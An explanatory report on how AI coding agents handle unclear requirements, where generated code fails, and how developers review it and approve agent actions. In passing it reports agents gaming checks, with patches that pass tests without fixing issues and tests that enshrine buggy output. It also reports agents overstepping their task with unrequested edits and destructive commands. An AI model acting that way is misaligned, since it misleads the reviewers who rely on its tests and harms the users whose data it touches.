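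AI agents have more trouble judging when to ask a question than asking one when told to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each. One task referred to "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague at any time. With all the facts supplied, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved only 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On tasks in larger codebases, success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

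Part of this collapse comes from the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it will notice all four only about 13% of the time. Real projects may succeed despite a missed gap, or may fail in ways that nobody notices for months. The models tested were also older than those now in use.

In a further test from the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Most of the gaps became visible only after work had begun, so asking questions only at the start would have missed them.

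Li and colleagues nevertheless had the agent ask all its questions before building, since clients are often unavailable once a long project is under way. They turned 100 of the Upwork jobs into a benchmark in which the agent questions a simulated client, with no limit on questioning, and then builds the software alone. They ran two models under three conditions. The figures are the share of projects that passed every test.

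| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | With full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a 67% pass rate after questioning the client. Missing information lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate by 69 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 43 of them.

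The first column probably exaggerates the harm of not asking. The tests start each program in a set way and expect its output in a set format. An agent that never asks has to guess both, so some useful programs may have failed. The middle column overstates the agents' ability, because they were instructed to ask and the simulated client was better than a real one. It knew every requirement, and a second AI system checked its answers before the agent saw them. A real client like the librarian can't tell an agent that she dislikes twelve emails until she has discovered it herself, however good the question.

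Users also can't answer every question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that missing information cut an agent's success from 43.8% to 23.7%. The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could observe, such as the address in an error message, rather than the program's internal workings. Beyond a certain number, extra questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. A small model they trained to choose its questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 per task instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) similarly selects questions whose answers would change how the program behaves.

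A model can learn what a user wants and still produce faulty software. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and criticises each draft. Leading models worked out most of what the user wanted, but they forgot some requirements and introduced bugs as the feedback accumulated.

### Writing the specification first

In specification-first development, developers try to settle these questions in writing before any code exists. A developer describes the goal, and an agent drafts a specification, usually followed by a design and a list of tasks. The developer corrects the drafts, and the agent writes code from them. Tools for this include GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, distinguishes teams that write a specification only to get started, teams that keep it up to date alongside the code, and teams that edit only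 the specification and regenerate the code from it.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* gives the main argument for the method, which is that a reviewed specification is easier to fix than generated code. In the insurer's case, a contracts manager would more easily spot "divide by 365" in a one-page document than the same number in a program.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked at how this works outside the toolmakers' own demonstrations. They interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 public projects. Most practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, but could not separate this effect from the improvement in models over the same months. One team reported on Reddit that runs that started from a specification used two to three times as many tokens (the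 units of text by which AI companies charge) and took about twice as long, though the team could not prove that the code was any better.

A more controlled comparison found a modest benefit from executable specifications. *CodeSpec* (2026), a system that writes them, scored 49.9% on a benchmark of 200 feature requests, at $0.16 per task. Claude Code, running the same underlying model, scored 41.1% at $0.10. The scores include partial credit, and the difference in fully completed tasks was smaller, at 28 against 23. Because the benchmark fixes what counts as correct, it measures how well a system builds to a specification, not whether the specification was what anyone needed.

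Somebody also has to keep the specification current. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a specification says that a user's session expires after 30 minutes, and the limit in the code is later raised to 60 on purpose. If nobody updates the specification, the next agent to read it may change the code back. An automated check can detect that the code and the specification disagree but can't determine which is wrong. For such reasons, most practitioners skipped the method for small fixes and used it mainly for new features.

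The larger difficulty is that people don't read the specifications closely. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read them only in part or had other agents review them. If one agent then writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three, as it would at the insurer. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the developer having to work out what she wants before handing over the task. A developer who approves a long draft without reading it misses that benefit but still incurs the expense.

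### More apps, but no more use

Sales and downloads are another sign of whether developers are making what people want. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents arrived and about 100,000 in April 2026. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) cites a separate count in which app releases rose 60% in a year. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google Play had a mild recovery after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

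Demirer and colleagues then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's two stores. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new apps with almost no users also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

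One possible explanation is that the additional apps are weak. AI has made it easier to write and publish an app, but someone still has to test, polish and adjust it until it suits users, and that work may be as slow as before. People may also be publishing apps that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort. The other explanation is that the apps are no worse but users haven't found them. Search rankings and recommendations can show only so many apps, and people don't have more spare time just because there are more apps to try. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart with their data, which end in early 2026 and leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

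They do reject a third possibility, that the new apps suit their users better even though total use is unchanged. They argue that more of the apps would then have reached at least a small audience. That conclusion seems too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with ten or more ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. So some people may be better served even if most of the additional apps go unused.

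### The case for learning by trial

*The Contract Discovery Bottleneck* (2026), a blog post prompted by an agent's password-reset link that worked more than once, argues that the hard part is now deciding what "correct" means. This difficulty is old. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* cites industry reports from the 1990s that traced the most expensive defects to missing or misunderstood requirements. But deciding what to build now takes up a larger share of the work. If a feature used to take one day to decide on and four to write, and an agent cuts the writing to half a day, deciding goes from a fifth of the job to two thirds, even though it is no harder than before.

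One counterargument is that teams have less need to decide in advance when code is quick to produce. A team can build three versions of the reminder in an afternoon, show them to members and keep the one they like. Some of the practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did this when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, and one said that "the more you create, the better you'll become at knowing what you want". The finding that agents discover most gaps only after starting work also supports this argument.

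Testing a prototype with users works well for catching the twelve emails, because the first member to receive them will complain that morning, but it works badly for the refund. A prototype built in 2026 would calculate refunds correctly until somebody cancelled a policy that included 29 February 2028, and few customers would report being paid $2.49 too much. Someone has to read the contract first to find rules like that, which seldom apply and whose violation nobody sees. Trials also need users, and the maker of an app with fewer than ten ratings has very little feedback to learn from.

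## Where generated code works and where it fails

Once a team knows what it wants, it still has to check whether the agent's code does it. Agents now do some kinds of work very reliably, but in others they make the same kinds of mistakes across projects. A reviewer with only three hours a week needs to know which work is reliable and which is prone to these mistakes.

### Tasks a computer can mark

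*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Neither horizon measures how long the agent runs, which may be minutes for a task that would take a person all day.

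In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks that take people that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that by November 2026 public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

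The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR has to estimate how long people need for each task, sometimes from very few successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimated human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

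Agents do best on checkable tasks partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. A computer can test a million attempts at a sorting function, but people can't grade software design choices at that scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

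A check also helps while the agent is working. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each try, and a test detects every failure. With three independent tries, it will succeed 87.5% of the time. Without the test, it can't tell which attempt to keep, so its success rate stays at 50%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because an agent that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again, but the advantage is still large.

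METR also set tasks that only people could judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, which is hard to reconcile with none being useful. Either way, the models are improving at such work but remain weaker at it than at coding.

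### Success on everyday work

Most tasks that employees give agents are messier than METR tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks inside the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that these estimates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

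Agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A computer can measure both the speed and the output of serving code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. Serving code is probably also harder for agents because it has to fit into a large existing system, where a change that is correct by itself can still conflict with another part.

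Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with METR's. He calculates that at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, an agent expected to reliably handle five-and-a-half-hour tasks would in practice handle ten-minute tasks.

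Some of that gap may come from what counts as a failure. An employee can give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible, or step in because she has changed her mind, whereas a benchmark's goal is fixed in advance. The company figures are still the better guide for a developer deciding how closely to check a piece of work, because her tasks can also prove impossible or change midway. Both company success rates also improved quickly, one doubling and the other nearly tripling in seven months.

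### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from twelve open-source projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. A patch that passes counts as a solution, even if the project's maintainers would not want it.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 patches by five AI models as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

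Even after that adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers rejecting good work over minor faults does not seem to explain the gap, although they turned down nearly a third of their own projects' code. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and around 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR used 80% as the pass mark, the models' scores were still only about half their automated test scores.

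Unlike human contributors, the agents had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, which put them at a disadvantage. METR does not conclude that they were incapable of mergeable work, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. However, METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the study more lenient.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The closest thing to a follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and wrote a marking scheme for each task, covering whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and other things a reviewer would care about. The tasks and standards differ from METR's, so a higher score on FrontierCode would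 not by itself show that the gap has closed.

The automated scores also have problems. OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that some of the benchmark's tests were faulty and that models had been trained on some of its problems. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but five months later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Leaked answers can inflate a model's score, and tests that check for requirements the task never mentioned can lower it by rejecting good patches. Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit that lists such hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers.

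### Edge cases

The library charges 20 cents a day for a late book, up to a maximum of $5. An agent writes:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    return min(0.20 * days_late, 5.00)
```

The function correctly charges $2.00 for a book that is ten days late and $5.00 for one that is forty days late. But if a member returns a book three days early, `days_late` is −3 and the function charges −$0.60, which means the library owes her money.

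This is a functional bug, in which the program runs but gives a wrong result. A stability bug stops the program from running. For example, if the same agent calculates a member's average delay by dividing her total days late by her number of late books, the page will crash for everyone who has never been late. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found these two categories reported most often. It traces many of the bugs to hallucination, in which a model invents something that does not exist, such as a function that a code library never contained.

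The review covers research from 2020 to June 2026. Its categories are still useful, but its older bug rates are out of date because many of the models it covers are obsolete. An agent that runs its code will now usually find an invented function within seconds, because the program stops with an error. It won't find the negative fee that way, because the program runs without an error.

Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix. Omitted edge cases and unconfirmed assumptions were among the hardest to diagnose, because they resembled the mistakes people make. If agents now remove most of the easy errors, the bugs that reach a reviewer will be harder on average, even if there are fewer of them.

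### Security flaws

Suppose the library adds a page where members can see what they have borrowed, at an address that ends in `member=1042`. The agent's code looks up member 1042 and displays the right list, but it never checks who is asking, so anyone who changes the number to 1043 can read another member's borrowing history.

Every ordinary test of this page passes because members who visit it normally see the correct books. To catch the flaw, someone has to write a test that acts like an intruder. A security requirement can therefore be tested in principle, but an agent will see a failed test only if someone thought of the attack.

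The best-known figure on security is that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot generated in one study contained vulnerabilities. Gao and colleagues cite it, along with later work that found Copilot still often wrote insecure code after it gained a filter to prevent this. The 40% describes an early autocomplete tool and shouldn't be used as an estimate for an agent of late 2026, but that doesn't mean the problem has gone away. Maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch because it didn't work, broke other code or was poor quality, but the study had no separate category for security, so its results can't show whether newer models write more secure code.

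### Changes larger than the task

Fixing the negative fee takes one line that sets a minimum of zero. An agent might add that line but also rename the function, rearrange the file and add a setting for other currencies in case the library needs it later. The fee would be correct, but the reviewer would have to read sixty changed lines.

In *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the reference patches written by human developers. The agents' patches were consistently longer, even for agents that solved most of the tasks. The reference patches are short, averaging about 17 changed lines in METR's sample.

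Length isn't a defect in itself. Some of the additional lines may handle cases that the human author ignored, and a maintainer who knows the code well will often find a shorter fix than any newcomer, human or AI. But each unnecessary change takes time to read and could break working code. The excess may be smaller in practice than on benchmarks. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests grew by only about 6% in lines of code after agents arrived, perhaps because developers trim or split an agent's work before submitting it.

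### Duplicated code that looks different

An agent that writes the library's 21-day rule a second time, in a new file, may have failed to recognise the first copy. In October 2026, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested this kind of recognition in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. They generated programs from scratch, which let them make a task larger without changing anything else about it.

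Researchers began with 6,840 editing tasks. In one type, a function receives a new input that the model must pass through as many as 200 other functions. Language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Agents, which had tools, mostly remained near perfect because they could search the files for a name or write a short script to make all the edits at once. On most of the larger tasks, the small model GPT-5.4 Mini did better with tools than the much stronger GPT-5.5 did without them.

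The researchers then designed a task that a script can't easily solve. The agent receives two sections of code that do almost the same calculations, and has to move everything they share into one common place, leaving only the real differences behind. The shared lines do not look alike. One section might contain the first of these lines, and the other section the second:

```python
total = 3 * price + fee
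t = fee + price + price + price
```

These always give the same result, so the agent should merge them. If the second line added the price only twice, the agent should leave both where they are.

Here the agents' accuracy fell steeply as the sections grew from 5 lines to 200, and it also fell when the sections differed in five places rather than one. Giving matching variables the same names helped more than removing any other disguise, which suggests that the agents relied on names to recognise what code does. The program still behaved correctly afterwards in over 90% of cases. In most failures, the agents left too many duplicate lines in both sections.

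This mistake is safer for users, but it creates the same maintenance problem as the second 21-day rule. The test scores are weak evidence of how often it happens in real projects, because the tests use arithmetic that no one would write by hand and count a merge as failed if it leaves even one unnecessary duplicate.

Balepur and colleagues looked for the same weakness in records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that spent more steps reading and analysing code were more likely to fail. The number of these steps had a correlation of −0.20 with success, compared with −0.16 for the number of lines edited. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success. Agents also read more when they are struggling, so some of the reading may be a result of difficulty rather than a cause.

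### A project's conventions

Many projects have rules that a newcomer could not guess from the task. The library's developers send every email through one shared function, which skips members who have unsubscribed. If an agent writes code that contacts the mail server directly, the code will pass its tests and the reminders will arrive on time, but they will also go to members who have unsubscribed.

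Other conventions, such as how to name things or where to put a file, matter less. METR counted breaches of both kinds as code quality problems, along with needlessly wordy code, and these problems were a common reason for maintainers to reject patches that worked.

Writing a project's rules down helps agents follow them. Balepur and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 200 additional instructions to follow while editing, and accuracy dropped noticeably only at 200. Claude Opus 4.7 held up even then. The instructions were simple and explicit, such as adding a comment or a temporary value. Agents will keep breaking conventions that senior developers know but haven't written down, however well the model follows instructions.

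### Tests that repeat the mistake

Suppose the library's developer asks the agent to add tests for the late fee. The agent runs the function with −3 days, gets −0.60, and writes a test that expects −0.60. All the tests pass. When somebody later corrects the fee to zero, that test fails, and the next agent to work on the code may bring back the negative fee to make it pass.

Wang and colleagues point out that when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The reviewer has to work out whether the tests express what the team wanted, which may take as long as reading the code. Wang and colleagues still value tests that people design carefully, because each one records a requirement once and enforces it from then on.

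A developer can check with little effort whether a set of tests detects errors by deliberately breaking the code. If she changes the 20 cents to 30 and every test still passes, the tests are not checking the fee. This technique, called mutation testing, exposes tests that are too weak, but not a test that is strict and wrong, like the one that expects −0.60. As with the insurer's refund, the correct figure has to come from outside the code, here from the library's published list of charges.

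### What newer models have fixed

In METR's reviews, the defects in generated patches became less serious with each new Claude model over about a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced far more patches than 3.5 Sonnet that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without solving the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, the overall pass rate barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had nothing worse than poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. The pattern did not extend to every company, since OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same period, was substantially weaker on code quality.

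The biggest declines have been in outright failures on well-defined tasks and in mistakes when searching a large codebase or repeating an edit throughout it. Agents also follow a project's style and conventions better when the project states them. They still write long patches, even though they succeed more often. In October 2026, tests found that agents still missed disguised duplicates. The strongest models in those tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. Whether security and self-confirming tests have improved is unknown, because the studies that compared successive models did not measure either.

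A reviewer can use this table to decide where to begin. The rows on bug fixes, repeated edits and merging code follow the studies fairly closely, while the others are based more on reasoning about what a test can detect.

| Type of task | What usually holds | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that someone can reproduce | The reported case now works | Neighbouring cases, and any file the fix did not need to touch |
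| Making the same edit in many places | The edit is everywhere it should be | Places that build the affected name while the program runs, which a search can miss |
| Speeding up code towards a measured target | The measurement improves | Whether unusual inputs still give the same results |
| Adding a feature to an old codebase | Ordinary use works | Whether the project already had code for part of it, and which shared functions the agent bypassed |
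| Merging similar pieces of code | The program behaves as before | Duplicates left behind under different names |
| Handling accounts, payments or personal data | The right user sees the right thing | What the wrong user can see or do |
| Writing tests for existing code | The tests run and pass | Where the expected values came from |
| Choosing a design | The proposal is plausible and well explained | The choice itself, before any of the code |

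## How developers check generated code, and what gets past them

Knowing where agents tend to fail helps a reviewer decide where to look. She still has to decide how thoroughly to check, which could mean two minutes of clicking or a day of reading. Quick checks and slow ones find different faults.

### Five ways to check one change

In another invented case, the library wants to let members reserve books that are out on loan. The specification reads, "When a reserved book comes back, email the first person in the queue and hold the book for seven days, then offer it to the next person." An agent submits a pull request, and its tests pass.

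Running the program is the easiest check. The developer reserves a book, marks it as returned and sees the email arrive. This would reveal a broken button, a crash or an unreadable page, and she sees the feature as members will. But she sees only the cases she tries. To find out what happens on the eighth day, she would have to wait a week or change the computer's clock.

Reading the tests takes a little longer and shows which cases they cover. All three of the agent's tests have one person in the queue. The developer tries it with two, and the email wrongly goes to whoever reserved the book most recently. Seeing only that the tests passed would not have led her to try this. As with the late fee, though, she needs another source to check whether the expected results in the tests are right.

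She compares the change with its requirements by going through the specification one clause at a time and looking for the code that satisfies each clause. This is a good way to notice missing code, which doesn't crash or appear on the screen. Here, no code offers the book to the next person after seven days. The comparison can't reveal an unwritten need, and it gives her no reason to look at changes that nobody requested.

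For those she needs the diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. The agent has also tidied the function that records returned books and deleted the line that stops a late fee from growing. Reservations work without that line, and the library has no test for it, so the earlier checks would have missed the problem. But a diff leaves out most of the code that the agent didn't touch.

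The most laborious check is to understand the change well enough to explain it and predict its effects on the rest of the system. For example, a developer checking a new reservation feature for a library website reads how the site handles books on loan. She discovers that the old renewal page still lets a borrower renew a book that someone else has reserved. The first person in the queue could wait for months, although no line in the diff is wrong. Finding this problem may take longer than writing the feature by hand, and she can still overestimate how well she understands the change.

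Developers don't always choose the easiest of these checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of the 203 respondents compared an agent's output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach behind a change. Only 38% relied on automated tests. These figures don't measure how thorough the checks were, but 69% of respondents agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce, so many who inspect diffs probably skim them.

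Nobody has yet established how developers decide that they have checked enough. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to investigate this but has no results yet, because it is a registered report, which describes a study's methods before the main work is done. The researchers have collected 163 survey responses from software professionals in Finland and intend to interview 20 to 50 people. In some interviews, they will keep asking "why" until they can trace a practice, such as refusing to let AI review AI-generated code, to a goal or value, such as professional integrity.

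### Why reviewing is harder than it looks

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this requirement a built-in control gate and argues that it disappears when an agent writes the change. If the tests pass, a reviewer can approve code she doesn't understand, with no sign at the time that she has done so.

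She therefore has to judge her own understanding, and people are often bad at this. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand a mechanism in far more detail than they do. The original study asked students to explain devices such as a sewing machine and a can opener. People can have the same illusion about code. The library's developer may think she understands the reservation queue until a colleague asks what happens when the first person in it has closed their account.

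Generated code also contains few signs that something is wrong. Spinellis argues that a reviewer can often catch a human programmer's slip by thinking about the problem differently, whereas a language model produces code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. An agent's wrong line usually reads as smoothly as the correct lines around it, without the clumsy name or the comment admitting doubt that an unsure colleague might leave.

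Automation bias makes this worse. People tend to trust automated systems more than they should and to check less themselves. They accept bad suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and overlook omissions, such as a missing test. The result is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong output without checking it adequately.

Spinellis applies general findings from psychology to code review and reports no experiment of his own. The control gate was also never perfect, since programmers were pasting code they didn't understand from websites long before agents existed. Still, 51% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those developers knew they didn't fully understand the code, so warning them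 about overconfidence would not solve the problem.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that difficulty leads to over-reliance. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision to the code. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. The experiment doesn't test Spinellis's point about fluency, because the label doesn't change how the code reads. It does suggest that telling reviewers an AI wrote a revision won't by itself make them better at finding its faults.

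### The standards reviewers describe

Reviewers nevertheless report treating AI-authored changes quite differently from those written by people. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each respondent answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI.

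| Share of respondents who | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
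| Ask for clarification to verify it | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Block approval if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing because it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers use tests more for AI-authored changes but accept them less often as grounds for approval. Both can be true because a test can help someone investigate a change without settling whether it is safe. For example, the library's developer learned from a gap in the agent's tests that nobody had tried a queue of two.

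The fall in requests for clarification is more worrying. A human author can usually explain why she wrote a line, but the person who submits an agent's work may not know. One respondent wrote, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". Of the 158 respondents who described AI-authored changes as harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its domain, and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong.

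In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents did not report using more kinds of check on AI-authored code than on human-authored code. For difficult logic, the averages were 2.9 and 3.0 respectively. Respondents described putting less effort into understanding the author's intent and writing feedback, and more into running the code and checking its context. The survey ranked these activities by time but did not measure how long they took, so it can't show whether reviews took longer.

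Its design may also have exaggerated the contrast. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human one first, which invites different answers. The experiment with labels suggests that people who say they are stricter may not be better at catching faults.

Review records show less extra scrutiny of AI-generated code than the survey suggests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had received no review. That figure seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a human wrote the pull request. In projects that had both kinds, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans' went unreviewed.

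AI systems did much of the reviewing in those shared projects. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% of their comments on humans' pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much human judgment an agent's code received.

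These records don't show how closely a maintainer read a change before merging it, and their category for genuine human review includes remarks such as "thanks". Rahman and colleagues cite a contrasting analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that AI-generated code went through more rounds of human review than human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to stricter reviewers, worse drafts or both.

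### Approving what an agent does

Code review comes too late to stop damage an agent does while it works. An agent working on a library's reservation system might ask permission to clear old records before it runs a test. If the developer approves and the command runs on the library's real database, hundreds of members lose their places in the queue.

A reviewer can go back to a diff, which shows changes that have already been made. When a developer gets an action request, she has to stop in the middle of a task and predict what a command will do.

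Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

People who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving agents' actions. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-generated code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance.

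Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who know agents well may watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong instead of studying each request, and 57% of respondents said they did this. Repeated warnings may also play a part, since people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

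Inspecting diffs was one habit that did correlate with caution. Respondents who did it were less likely to allow destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, a preview of what a command will change might also help.

These findings are all self-reported. Quick approval is often sensible, such as when an agent repeatedly asks to run the same harmless test, and the survey can't distinguish these approvals from reckless ones. But only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so if an approval caused damage, most would have trouble working out which one it was.

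### Misjudging the time saved

How much time a developer has to check code depends partly on how much time AI saves her, which developers have badly misjudged. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one.

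The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The 19% slowdown is now dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used the trial's main editing tool before. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might still be useful in other settings, and that later models might do better in this one. The developers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed is the more lasting finding, because they were experienced and were estimating the effect on their own work just after they had done it.

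A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and gave reasons not to rely on them.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

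Both later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a saving. The larger problem is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. For example, AI might save a developer 90% of the time on two of ten equally long tasks and nothing on the other eight. If she submits only those eight, the trial will find no effect, although AI would have saved her 18% overall.

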